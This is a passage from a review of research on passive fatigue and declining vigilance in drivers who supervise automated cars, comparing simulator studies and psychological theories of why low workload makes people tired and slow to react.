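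The alpha results also contain a reporting error. The same test statistic and *p* value appear for all six periods, but the difference is reported as significant in two and not significant in the other four. The researchers also proposed an alpha threshold for passive fatigue, with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. They derived it by counting the highway supervisors as fatigued and the highway manual drivers as awake, so it distinguishes supervisors from drivers, who may or may not differ in fatigue.

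Self-ratings again did not distinguish the two. Sleepiness, lack of energy and lack of motivation all increased over the hour, but not significantly more with automation than with manual driving.

### Combining automation with lost sleep

The most direct way to compare passive fatigue with sleepiness is to vary automation and sleep in the same experiment. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, did this with 60 drivers in a simulator. Half slept normally, averaging 7 hours 52 minutes, and came in the morning or afternoon. The others slept an average of 4 hours 52 minutes and came between 8 pm and midnight. Half of each group drove manually, and the other half rode in a Level 3 car with nothing else to do.

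Every five minutes, trained observers rated the drivers' tiredness from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired), using signs such as slow blinks, yawning and nodding. Drivers who had slept too little continued until observers rated them at least 3 (moderately tired), and then had to deal with a critical traffic situation. Well-rested drivers faced the same situation after about an hour. The table combines ratings from an earlier conference abstract, *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, with onset times from *Tiredness and level 3* (2017), a report by UDV, the German insurers' accident research unit.

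| Group | Average rating after 15 minutes | When half looked moderately tired |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sleep, manual driving | 0.7 | not within the hour |
| Short sleep, manual driving | 1.2 | about 40 minutes |
| Normal sleep, automation | 1.6 | about 35 minutes |
| Short sleep, automation | 3.1 | about 20 minutes |

The 15-minute ratings are the fairest to compare because the researchers let nobody finish earlier. Later averages leave out the sleep-deprived drivers who had already become moderately tired.

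Automation clearly made people look tired even in the daytime and after they had slept well. This is the strongest evidence for passive fatigue, because lack of sleep cannot fully explain it. But passive and sleep-related fatigue could both end in ordinary sleepiness, even if Chong and Baldwin are right that they have different origins. The observers' scale cannot show whether they do, because its higher levels consist mostly of signs of falling asleep, and a driver who was fatigued in some other way would have scored low.

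Sleep loss and automation also seem to have strengthened each other's effects. After 15 minutes, short sleep had raised the average rating by 0.5 points in manual driving but by 1.5 points with automation. One would expect this if a dull task brings out sleepiness that activity keeps in check. However, the conference abstract gives no significance test for this pattern, and each group had only 15 people. The sleep-deprived drivers also came late in the evening and drove through simulated darkness, so sleep was not the only difference between the groups.

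One result hints that the two kinds of tiredness differ. Observers had rated the sleep-deprived and rested drivers as about equally tired, but when prompted to take over, the sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation and the rested drivers took 2.4 seconds. Only about 30 percent of the sleep-deprived drivers were slower, and the conference abstract describes the difference as marginal.

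The researchers told the drivers with automation that they did not have to monitor it constantly because the car would always warn them. These drivers were therefore close to being passengers, and their situation does not strictly fit the 2001 definition of passive fatigue. Many still became drowsy, which suggests that sitting idle is enough to cause drowsiness even without a duty to monitor, although the experiment had no group with that duty for comparison.

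A later experiment also varied sleep but put everyone in an automated car. Meteier, Favre and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of driver fatigue in conditionally automated driving using physiological signals*, had 63 young drivers take two half-hour drives, one through monotonous countryside and one through a city. About half had slept less than six hours, and they rated themselves 1.3 points sleepier on a 10-point scale than the rest. Across both groups, sleepiness rose by an average of 0.9 points in the countryside but did not rise in the city. Half an hour of idleness therefore does not always make people feel sleepier if the view is lively.

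Short sleep did not significantly change the average heart and skin measures, but a machine-learning model seemed to identify the sleep-deprived drivers from one-minute recordings with 99 percent accuracy. The researchers had divided the recordings at random into training and test sets, so recordings from the same person probably ended up in both. The model could have distinguished between individuals instead of detecting sleep loss. With one recording per drive, its accuracy was 71 percent.

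Meteier and colleagues call passive fatigue "sleepiness" and measure it with a sleepiness scale, so their experiment could not have found a difference between the two. Using separate scales has not worked much better. In *Beyond the time-on-task* (2025), a 45-minute undemanding drive clearly raised scores on a sleepiness scale but only marginally raised scores on a fatigue scale. The researchers note that this fatigue scale may be better suited to chronic fatigue.

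### Boredom and complacency as explanations

Saxby and colleagues found a large loss of task engagement under automation, which is the best self-report evidence that passive fatigue is a distinct state. But boredom could explain much of this loss, since boredom and engagement correlated at −.68 in their 2007 data and so shared about 46 percent of their variation (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The rest may reflect something other than boredom, or imprecise measurement.

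In Meteier's experiment, drivers in the countryside rated themselves less aroused at the end than at the start, which fits fatigue better than restless boredom. Their mood also became slightly more negative, and the researchers suggest that they were bored. The final ratings are hard to interpret because participants gave them only after a dog had run into the road and they had taken control of the car.

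If boredom alone slowed people down, they should recover as soon as they have something to do. The supervisors in the van experiments were still slow about two minutes after they started driving again. This is some evidence against boredom, although they may still have been readjusting to the pedals. A better test would give people the same short reaction task after monitoring and after manual driving. Scanlon and colleagues used such a task and found that reactions were about 16 milliseconds slower after an hour-long drive than before it. But they averaged the results for the two kinds of drive, so it is unclear whether monitoring slowed people more than manual driving did.

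Complacency explains less of the evidence. A complacent supervisor looks away from the machine, whereas several of Vogelpohl's drivers closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. Scanlon's participants kept checking the road and judged nearly all the parked cars correctly, but they still had high alpha power and eye closure.

Trust may still have played a part in Vogelpohl's experiment, since drivers who believe the car will always warn them have little reason to fight off sleep. None of these experiments varied trust. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same drive but telling one that the automation often fails and the other that it almost never does. If the first group stayed alert for the whole hour, much of what looks like passive fatigue would depend on trust.

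### Studies from 2026

Recent work has done more to separate passive fatigue from active fatigue than from sleepiness. In *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 11 men drive for 80 minutes on two separate days, once on complex roads and once with cruise control on a monotonous highway. The men reached moderate fatigue after an average of 25 minutes on the highway and 34 minutes on the complex roads.

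The researchers divided beta power by the sum of theta and alpha power, a ratio that tends to be higher when people are engaged in a task. On the complex roads it rose from 0.97 to 1.16 as people became moderately fatigued, then fell to 0.91 when they were severely fatigued. On the highway it fell from 0.81 to 0.76 between moderate and severe fatigue. The early stages therefore looked different, but in severe fatigue the ratio fell on both kinds of road. Pulse variability also increased on both. The early difference may be partly because people were busier on the complex roads. All the participants had slept enough, so the experiment cannot show whether sleepiness would produce the pattern seen on the highway.

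*The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity, and takeover performance* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes fatigue as distinguishable from drowsiness. But after 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do, 80 percent of participants showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

Relative beta power, the share of total power in the beta band, fell in this experiment. Scanlon and colleagues had found higher beta power during monitoring, but they measured absolute power. The two results are compatible because beta's share can fall while its absolute power rises, if alpha power rises faster.

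*Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem most directly, by considering task demand and sleep restriction together. For passive fatigue, studying recovery could be more informative than comparing symptoms again. Researchers could have well-rested and sleep-deprived people monitor automation until their responses slow, then give some in each group a short nap and others an equally long spell of active driving. If well-rested people recovered fully with active driving but sleep-deprived people needed the nap, that would be a good reason to treat passive fatigue as separate from sleepiness, even though the two look alike on an EEG.

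## Why too little work might tire people

In the simulator experiments, people who supervised automation lost energy and interest within about 10 minutes, and they still braked late after two minutes back at the wheel. A theory of passive fatigue should explain both. Researchers developed most of the theories to explain missed signals during long watches. Only some also explain why a person with almost nothing to do would feel tired.

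*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, a 2026 paper on vigilance, divides the theories into two main camps. In underload theories, the watcher's attention drifts because watching is too easy, while in overload theories, watching is so demanding that it wears the watcher out. These explanations suggest different remedies, since a supervisor whose attention drifts may need more to do, while a worn-out one needs a rest.

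### Low arousal and the inverted U

In the simplest underload theory, arousal falls when little happens and the watcher rarely acts. A less aroused person responds more weakly to events and so notices a hazard late. On the inverted-U curve, usually traced to Yerkes and Dodson's work of 1908, too much arousal also harms performance. McWilliams and Ward place passive fatigue on the left, low-arousal side of the curve and active fatigue on the right. Pattyn, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*, use the same distinction to reconcile underload and overload theories. In their view, underload theories describe passive fatigue and overload theories describe active fatigue.

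Some physiological evidence supports the arousal theory. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced the vigilance decrement. Pattyn and colleagues cite results in which the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate, relaxed as performance declined. But different measures of arousal often give conflicting results. Davies and Parasuraman pointed out in 1982 that heart rate and skin conductance do not reliably track vigilance, although they thought brain recordings were more promising.

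The inverted U is also hard to test, because researchers can explain an improvement under extra work by placing the person left of the peak, and a decline by placing the person right of it. The curve makes a testable prediction only when researchers compare at least three levels of load. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Luna and others that did this. Performance declined markedly over time under low and high load but held up under intermediate load, as the curve predicts.

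However, the benefit was limited to detecting rare targets. People under intermediate load still slowed down on a simpler task in which every signal needed the same quick response. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024), did not reproduce the advantage of intermediate load.

Low arousal can explain why supervisors' eyes close and why they report little energy. It explains late braking less convincingly, because steering and using the pedals should wake a driver up. The theory would need to specify how long waking up takes, but the inverted U has no time scale.

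### Attention that shrinks to fit the task

In 2002 the psychologists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed malleable attentional resources theory to explain why too little demand might cause trouble. In this theory, a person's capacity for attention changes with demand. Many other theories treat that capacity as fixed, which can explain why too much demand causes trouble but not why too little would. Young and Stanton argued in *Attention and automation* (2002) that reducing an already manageable workload is not necessarily a good thing.

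Young writes in *Staying in Control* (2024) that when automation leaves an operator with little to do, the operator's attentional capacity shrinks to match. Young adds that greater reliability makes this worse because the operator rarely has to intervene, and intervening would raise the workload and restore attention. When the automation then fails, demand rises abruptly. Young and Birrell explain in *Task pre-loading* (2011) that the new demand can exceed the operator's reduced capacity, even if the same person could ordinarily have coped with it.

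Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a driver has 100 units of capacity when driving manually, and that dealing with a stopped lorry takes 80. After a spell of automated driving that demands only 15 units, the driver's capacity has shrunk to 50. The lorry still demands 80:

normal capacity: 100 − 80 = 20 units to spare

shrunken capacity: 50 − 80 = −30, or 30 units too few

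Before the lorry appeared, the driver was using only 15 of 50 units and would not have felt overloaded. Suppose also that capacity returns to 100 at a steady rate over one minute. It would then take

(80 − 50) / (50/60) = 36 seconds

to reach 80 units, and at 100 km/h the car would travel a kilometre in that time.

To measure capacity, Young and Stanton gave drivers a side task to do whenever they had attention to spare. Drivers mentally rotated pairs of figures and pressed a button to indicate whether they were the same, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The measure is

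attention ratio = correct responses to the side task / time spent looking at the side task

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) reports that Young and Stanton found that drivers had to look longer for each correct response as the level of automation increased. Young and Stanton took this as a sign that capacity had shrunk. For example, if a driver needs 100 seconds of looking instead of 80 to give 40 correct answers, the ratio falls from 0.5 correct answers per second to 0.4.

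The ratio might also fall because people are in less of a hurry, even if they could do just as much under pressure. A driver who is steering has to get back to the road and so has a reason to solve each figure quickly, while one whose car steers itself can take more time.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues used a measure that depends less on where people look. Twenty young adults took six simulated drives of five to six minutes each, three with manual control and three with partial automation. A tone sounded every second, and drivers pressed a button when they heard a rarer, higher tone. The researchers measured the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical response about 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone, which tends to be larger when a person gives the tone more attention. The P3 was smaller with automation, although drivers who didn't have to steer should have had more attention for the tones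 if capacity were fixed.

This is better evidence than the attention ratio, but it does not prove that capacity shrinks. Solís-Marcos and colleagues note that drivers may just put in less effort when the task is easy. The P3 and self-rated alertness also declined over the session. The researchers attribute this gradual decline to mental fatigue and treat the effect of automation as separate.

The main problem with using the theory to explain passive fatigue is timing. Young reports that capacity typically shrinks within the first minute of low demand and that full re-engagement can take up to a minute. This fast loss fits the differences that appear early in automated drives, but it does not explain why people should get worse between the tenth minute and the fortieth. If capacity recovers within a minute, the theory also does not explain why supervisors still braked late after two minutes.

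Low capacity may also matter less to an experienced driver. In one of Young's simulator studies, the car ahead slowed down and the automation failed to respond. Skilled drivers coped better than less experienced ones, although automation had underloaded both groups. Young attributes the difference to skilled drivers braking out of habit, with little conscious attention. The students in the first study by Saxby and colleagues averaged 20 years old, so more experienced drivers might have done better.

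### Watching as hard work

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that watching is demanding because the observer has to keep attending to a dull display and deciding whether anything is wrong. In their theory, this work uses up a limited supply of mental resources that the observer cannot replenish during the watch, so the observer misses more signals as the watch goes on.

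This account explains tiredness more directly than the underload theories do. Supervisors would be tired because they had worked hard, even though they had barely moved. But passive fatigue would then have much the same cause as active fatigue. McWilliams and Ward combine the two ideas by defining passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by a task with low demands, but Pattyn's group associates depletion only with active fatigue.

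Warm and colleagues draw on evidence from workload ratings, brain measures, reports of stress and comparisons between types of task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) likewise thought the high workload of vigilance tasks fit declining resources better than declining arousal. Hemmerich and colleagues add that performance fell faster on more demanding tasks in several experiments, and that lost sleep seems to make this worse.

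The theory is less certain to apply to a self-steering car. The supervisors studied by Saxby and colleagues rated their workload lower than normal drivers did, but their only task was to notice when a diamond turned into an arrow. People who have to judge hazards in traffic can find automated driving much more demanding.

Nobody has established what the resource is. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that resource theory concerns specific executive processes, those that control attention and action, and not a general store of willpower. This narrows the claim but doesn't identify anything researchers could measure directly. Some have measured blood flow instead, as in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009). But Chong and Baldwin point out that blood flow shows how much oxygen is delivered, which can change without a matching change in the brain's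 energy use. The brain's total energy use is nearly the same at rest as during a task, and local differences in blood flow are 5 percent or less.

A shortage of sugar is not a convincing explanation either. Some experiments suggested that people recover self-control by consuming glucose, but Pattyn and colleagues cite others in which rinsing the mouth with a sweet drink was enough. A rinse supplies hardly any fuel, so it may work as a reward. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a compromise in which the brain has a reserve of stored sugar but uses it only when continuing seems worthwhile, so performance would depend on motivation as well as supply.

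Activity while awake strengthens connections between brain cells, and deep sleep brings them back into balance. Chong and Baldwin suggest that active fatigue could result from this strengthening building up, rather than from something running out. They propose a different mechanism for passive fatigue.

### Effort that people withdraw

Someone who performs poorly may have run out of resources, or may have withdrawn effort while still being able to do better. In Hancock and Warm's model, people adapt to the demands of a task, and too little demand can disrupt this adaptation. The psychologist Robert Hockey described two ways people respond to prolonged demands they have little control over. As Saxby and colleagues summarise it, people in the "strain" mode keep up their performance, but this takes effort and causes discomfort. In the "disengagement" mode, they settle for a lower standard, which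 relieves the discomfort, but their performance may suffer.

Hockey's model fits the pattern in the simulator quite well, since the drivers who fought the wind showed strain and the supervisors disengaged. Supervisors can also lower their standard for monitoring without any immediate consequence, because the car stays in its lane whether or not they watch properly. For this reason, Solís-Marcos and colleagues warn that a loss of attention may go unnoticed until the driver has to act.

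Under the opportunity-cost model that Kurzban and others proposed in 2013, people weigh the value of continuing a task against the value of what they could be doing instead, usually without being aware of it. The longer an unrewarding watch goes on, the more attractive the alternatives become, which gives people a reason to put in less effort. Tiredness would then reflect what they are giving up, which would explain how people can tire without doing much.

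High stakes should keep effort up, and some evidence suggests they do. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time, and they suggest that the consequences of a miss help explain this. But professional mammogram readers differ from students in a laboratory in training and experience as well as in motivation.

The supervisors' coping scores do not fit the theory. Saxby and colleagues expected passive fatigue to reduce task-focused coping, but it did not. However, if people can withdraw effort without noticing, a questionnaire can't refute the theory, so researchers need a behavioural test.

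### Fading goals and wandering thoughts

Watchers may have temporarily lost track of the task, in which case effort may not be the problem. *A review of visual sustained attention* (2023) lists "goal habituation" among the underload explanations. To watch for a failure, a person has to keep the goal of watching active in mind. A signal or a decision would refresh the goal, but a quiet watch has neither, so the goal fades from mind much as a constant background noise does. Watchers could still state their instructions if asked, but the instructions no longer guide where they look.

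Mackworth's telephone call reduced or removed the decrement, which fits this idea because an interruption makes a person return to the task and take up the goal again. The high accuracy of Scanlon's supervisors fits too, since they had to judge a parked car about every five seconds and had little time to forget what they were doing. But any theory in which stimulation helps can also explain these results. Helton and Russell concluded in 2017 that rest does more for vigilance than other interruptions, which is hard to explain if any break should refresh the goal.

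Goal decay explains little about tiredness itself. It also does not easily explain the late braking, because taking back the wheel is a very strong reminder to drive.

Mind-wandering may fill the gap that a fading goal leaves. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a theory in 2015 that borrows from both camps. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) lists its claims, which amount to the following argument:

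1. A person has a limited amount of attention, and thoughts about other things use some of it.
2. The mind's natural state is to wander, so attention is always drawn towards such thoughts.
3. Executive control keeps attention on the task.
4. This control weakens with time on task, so more attention goes to other thoughts.
5. Performance suffers once the task needs more attention than it is getting.

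Unlike in the depletion theory, the total amount of attention stays the same and only its allocation changes. The last step also explains how supervisors can daydream for a long time without harm. Watching a car that is driving well may need little attention, so the effect of daydreaming shows only when something goes wrong.

Several studies support part of this argument. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* cites experiments in which people reported more mind-wandering, and performed worse, the longer they continued. Chong and Baldwin describe a study by Körber and others in which people monitored a self-driving simulator. Their pupils shrank over the drive, they reported more mind-wandering at the end, and they tended to respond more slowly to tones. These results don't show that mind-wandering caused the slower responses, because drowsiness might have caused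 all three changes.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that executive control weakens. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this claim and found that control and vigilance declined together. But according to Hemmerich and colleagues, the correlation between the two declines was fairly small, and another study found no decline in control. They also consider the proposed reason for the decline too abstract. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people switch to strategies that take less effort as they learn how rare the targets are, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from one in which people withdraw effort.

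### Arousal and reward in the brainstem

Chong and Baldwin try to explain what causes low arousal itself. They focus on the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that supplies nearly all the noradrenaline in the brain's outer layer. Noradrenaline affects how strongly brain cells respond to signals. The cells of the locus coeruleus fire at a baseline rate and also in short bursts in response to events that matter for the task. The bursts stand out best when the baseline is moderate. If the baseline is too low or too high, relevant and irrelevant events produce more similar responses, and the person is easily distracted.

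Two areas towards the front of the brain send the locus coeruleus signals about the task's costs and benefits. While the benefits outweigh the costs, its baseline activity stays moderate and attention stays on the task. As a watch continues, the costs of doing the task well tend to rise, and the rewards lose their appeal as they become familiar. Baseline activity then increases, and attention broadens to include alternatives that might be more rewarding. For a driver with nothing to do, daydreaming may be the best option. The account connects arousal, mind-wandering and the weighing of costs in a single mechanism.

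Chong and Baldwin leave one step unresolved, because they link the same tired state to both low and high baseline firing. They treat small pupils as a sign of a low baseline, and they cite experiments by Unsworth and Robison in which people with smaller pupils before a signal were less aroused, performed worse and had more unrelated thoughts. The shrinking pupils in Körber's study suggest the same about supervisors. But Chong and Baldwin also write that the baseline tends to be high in a state of low arousal, and their explanation of the search for alternatives requires a high baseline.

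A supervisor with too little to do may be either restless and looking for something else to think about, with a high baseline, or drowsy, with a low one. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the extremes in roughly this way, with low activity producing little engagement and high activity producing strong but unfocused engagement. The supervisor might also grow restless first and then, having found nothing better to do, become drowsy. In that case the pupils should widen before they shrink. Körber's participants showed an overall decrease in pupil size throughout, which does not support a restless phase, although averaging could have hidden a short one.

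Better pupil measurements may not settle this, because pupil size is only an indirect sign of locus coeruleus activity and researchers do not fully understand the connection. Until they can tell the two states apart, the account can explain either a rise or a fall in firing, which makes it difficult to refute.

### What happens when the task gets harder

Adding workload can help show whether tired people are doing badly because they have withdrawn effort or because they have depleted their resources. A harder task should bring the effort back if they withdrew it because the task seemed too easy to need much, but it should make their performance worse if their resources are used up.

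In *Task induced fatigue states and simulated driving performance*, Matthews and Desmond (2002) made drivers tired in a simulator and then measured their heading error on straight and curved sections of road. Fatigue increased heading error on the straight sections but not on the curves. If the drivers had been depleted, they should have had the most trouble on the curves, which demand more steering. On the straights, they also made fewer of the small steering movements that keep a car on course, and their coping scores showed less effort directed at the task.

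In a second study, fatigue affected drivers differently when their motivation changed, which would be surprising if they had no capacity for more effort. Matthews and Desmond concluded that tired drivers may be less aware that their driving has got worse. Once drivers notice a problem, they seem willing and able to make extra effort. This fits the supervisors' coping scores, since people who do not realise they are doing less will not report it.

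These results are probably the most direct evidence against depletion in driving, but they may not apply to passive fatigue. The drivers had to steer throughout, and Saxby and colleagues note that the study did not try to separate active from passive fatigue. Besides changing the workload, curves also make mistakes more obvious, which may be why they helped. A driver who stops steering on a curve leaves the lane almost at once, while on a straight road the car drifts slowly and the error is easy to miss.

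Outside driving, the results conflict. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which higher demands led to a larger vigilance decrement, and others in which people did worse on one easy task than on two tasks at once. The results may conflict partly because researchers count different things as harder. Hard-to-see targets tend to increase the decrement, while targets that vary more in appearance have improved performance. Variety makes a task more interesting as well as more difficult, so the improvement does not prove that the extra load itself helped.

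Studies of memory load have equally mixed results. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites one in which accuracy declined faster when people also had to remember locations than when they had to remember other things. This suggests that tasks compete for specific resources. But Hemmerich's review cites another in which memory load had no effect on the decrement, even when it drew on the same kind of memory as the vigilance task.

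A second task also takes attention from the first immediately, before anyone is tired, so researchers have to compare how fast performance declines as well as how good it is. Suppose detection falls from 95 to 80 percent over an hour of only watching, and from 88 to 85 percent with an added task (these figures are invented). With the added task, detection is 7 points lower at the start but 5 points higher by the end. An experiment that reported only the average, or only the first 10 minutes, could miss the benefit.

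Observers with too little capacity should become less sensitive, meaning they find it harder to tell a signal from its background, while observers whose minds wander should have occasional lapses in which they miss even an obvious signal. Hemmerich and colleagues report that a 2021 study found both changes, along with a growing reluctance to respond. Later studies using the same method again found the lapses and the reluctance, but not the loss of sensitivity. These results favour withdrawn effort or mind-wandering over depletion or shrinking capacity.

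*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) found that people's sensitivity to targets declined when they also had to do a tracking task. The decline was steady late in the sessions, whether the targets' display changed every second or every four seconds. The researchers attributed it to the effort of managing both tasks, but other results fitted underload and opportunity-cost theories better. They concluded that no single mechanism causes the decline.

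If so, the theories may explain different cases. Depletion is most plausible for people who are busy, and a person supervising a reliable car on an empty motorway usually isn't. For that person, withdrawn effort and wandering attention seem more likely explanations, although the evidence comes mostly from people doing other tasks.

A variant of the van experiments could test whether supervisors withdraw effort or become depleted. The manual stretch in those experiments was straight, and Matthews and Desmond's results suggest that tired drivers do worst on straight roads. Researchers could give half the participants a winding road instead. If the supervisors had withdrawn effort, the curves should bring it back, and the supervisors should brake about as quickly as people who had been driving all along. If they were depleted, the curves should increase the difference in braking time between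 the two groups.

### What each theory predicts

The table extends the comparison to three other changes: a quiet rest, payment for good performance, and more frequent failures for the supervisor to catch. The theorists have not stated every prediction, so some entries are inferences from the mechanism. "Adding work" means adding a moderate amount that lets the supervisor keep watching the automation.

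| Theory | Adding work | Resting quietly | Paying for performance | Raising the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | helps, up to a point | little help, may increase drowsiness | helps if it raises arousal | helps |
| Shrinking capacity | helps, by keeping capacity up | no help, since demand stays low | little help unless people take on more work | helps, by raising demand |
| Depleted resources | hurts, increasingly with time | helps | brief help at most | hurts if each failure takes effort to handle |
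| Withdrawn effort | helps if the task then seems to need effort | some help, by relieving discomfort | helps | helps, by showing that effort is necessary |
| Goal decay | helps if it brings the goal to mind | helps, because people restart the task | little help without reminders | helps, by refreshing the goal |
| Mind-wandering | helps if it leaves less room for other thoughts | helps if executive control recovers | helps if it strengthens control | helps, because targets seem more likely |
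| Locus coeruleus | helps only if it makes the task more rewarding | helps if rewards regain their appeal | helps | helps if catching failures is rewarding |

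## How checking decays and whether the decay feeds on itself

If passive fatigue matters for safety, supervisors should notice less as a watch goes on, and several simulator experiments have found that they do. There is much less evidence that this decline feeds on itself, because researchers have mostly studied one link in the proposed feedback loop at a time.

### Spotting hazards over 40 minutes

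The psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton ran three experiments on whether drivers of partly automated cars keep noticing hazards. In the first, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. They passed many cars stopped at junctions and had to press a button whenever one stuck out into their lane, because the automation could not detect this. Over the drive, the share of hazards they detected fell sharply, and they responded more slowly to those they detected. The study had only 22 participants, all young adults, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a news release about it.

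The second experiment, from 2019, tested whether more demanding monitoring makes people worse at it. Sixty licensed drivers, averaging about 20 years old, supervised a car travelling at 60 miles an hour along a straight road in fog. They passed stopped cars, each visible for only 325 milliseconds. About 5 percent of these were dangerous, protruding just 38 centimetres into the lane. Half the drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds and the other half every four seconds. The stopped cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

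Drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster or when they couldn't predict which side the cars would be on. Detection also declined over time, mainly between the first and second 10 minutes. According to a Rice University news release, accuracy fell 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Even in the first 10 minutes, the best success rate was about 88 percent.

The smaller declines are uncertain. At the slower rate, each driver met only eight dangerous cars in 10 minutes, so one extra miss lowered the score by 12.5 percentage points. The smallest decline was about half an extra miss per driver. In the most demanding condition, drivers met 16 dangerous cars in 10 minutes and missed two or three more at the end than at the start.

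The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads drivers and uses up their attention. Harder monitoring did lower detection throughout the drive, but that would happen whatever causes detection to decline over time. If monitoring used up drivers' attention, detection should also have fallen faster when monitoring was harder. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

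In the Rice release, DeLucia suggested a different cause, that people become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. The research paper treats complacency as a separate problem and argues that even drivers who monitor properly get worse. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers recorded button presses, not where people looked. A driver who missed a car may have looked away, or looked straight at it and misjudged a distance of 38 centimetres.

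### Sensitivity and response bias

Drivers can miss more hazards because they have lost sensitivity, or because their response bias has changed, making them more reluctant to press the button when in doubt. To separate the two, researchers also count false alarms, which are presses for cars that had stopped safely.

A common way to calculate sensitivity (*d*′) and bias (*c*) is

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

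*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For example, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28. A positive *c* means that the person is cautious about reporting a hazard. The table gives invented results for a driver who sees 100 dangerous and 100 safe cars in each period.

| Period | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Bias |
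|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 78 | 4 | 2.52 | 0.49 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 78 | 22 | 1.54 | 0 |

In both later cases the driver misses 22 hazards instead of 10. The cautious driver can still tell the cars apart almost as well as before, and a reminder that misses are dangerous might restore the hit rate. The less sensitive driver would respond to that reminder with even more false alarms.

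The 2019 experiment found both a loss of sensitivity and growing caution about reporting hazards, using related measures that do not assume a normal distribution. The growing caution may have come from the training, in which 10 percent of the cars were dangerous, about twice the share in the main drive. Drivers probably expected too many hazards at first and then adjusted. That adjustment could also explain part of the early fall in detection, but not the loss of sensitivity.

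Neither experiment included manual drivers, so the decline could have come from watching for badly parked cars for 40 minutes, with or without automation. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two kinds of driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to Scanlon and colleagues, both groups detected a decreasing share of hazards over 40 minutes, but only the drivers with automation became less able to tell hazards from non-hazards and increasingly prone to false alarms.

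This is the best evidence that automation itself makes checking decay faster. It also counts against the overload explanation, because the manual drivers declined less even though they had to steer as well as watch for hazards. Steering may have kept them alert, as underload theories predict. It may also have helped simply by making them keep looking at the road.

Only the fall in detection appeared in all three experiments. False alarms stayed about level in the first, fell in the second and rose among drivers of automated cars in the third. These drivers therefore do not reliably become more or less inclined to respond.

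A driver's state can also change without any measurable loss of performance. This may have happened in Körber's study, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), in which 20 participants supervised automated driving on a simulated six-lane motorway for 42.5 minutes. Their pupils shrank, their blinking changed, and their minds wandered, but the slowing of their reactions was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect. The simple reaction task may also have been too easy to show a decline, since a person can respond to an obvious signal while thinking about something else.

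### Why some watchers feel overworked

In Greenlee's 2019 experiment, drivers' average workload was clearly above the midpoint of the NASA Task Load Index, with high ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Saxby's participants who supervised the automation reported less workload than those who drove normally. This difference is odd because both Greenlee's drivers and Saxby's supervisors sat in a simulated car that drove itself.

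The findings differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Saxby's team compared supervisors with drivers, while the 2019 study compared supervisors' scores with the midpoint of the scale. A task can score above the midpoint and still be easier than driving.

The tasks were also very different. Greenlee's drivers had to judge a small gap in a third of a second, and did so 600 or 1,200 times in 40 minutes. Saxby's supervisors only had to notice if a diamond turned into an arrow, which never happened. Frequent judgements alone may not make monitoring hard, since Scanlon's participants passed a parked car about every five seconds and still rated monitoring as less work than driving. They judged nearly all the cars correctly, so the difficulty of each judgement may matter more than how often it comes. (Scanlon's figure includes the safe cars, however, which makes it look better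 than a detection rate.)

Distress had risen in every condition by the end of the 2019 experiment. Engagement fell significantly only in the fast condition, where cars came every two seconds, although the fast and slow conditions did not differ significantly from each other. Being busy and distressed is closer to active fatigue than to passive fatigue. Greenlee's experiments therefore show that checking decays under automation, but not that passive fatigue causes the decay.

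A driver supervising a real car on an empty motorway probably has more in common with Saxby's participants. A stopped lorry is easy to recognise, and the driver may not meet one for months. In fog or heavy traffic, the same driver may have to make difficult judgements constantly. Cabrall (2016) reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study vigilance in driving and found that they have little in common with the tasks used to study the classic vigilance decrement. He concluded that it remains unclear what vigilance consists of on a real road.

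### From reliable automation to weaker checking

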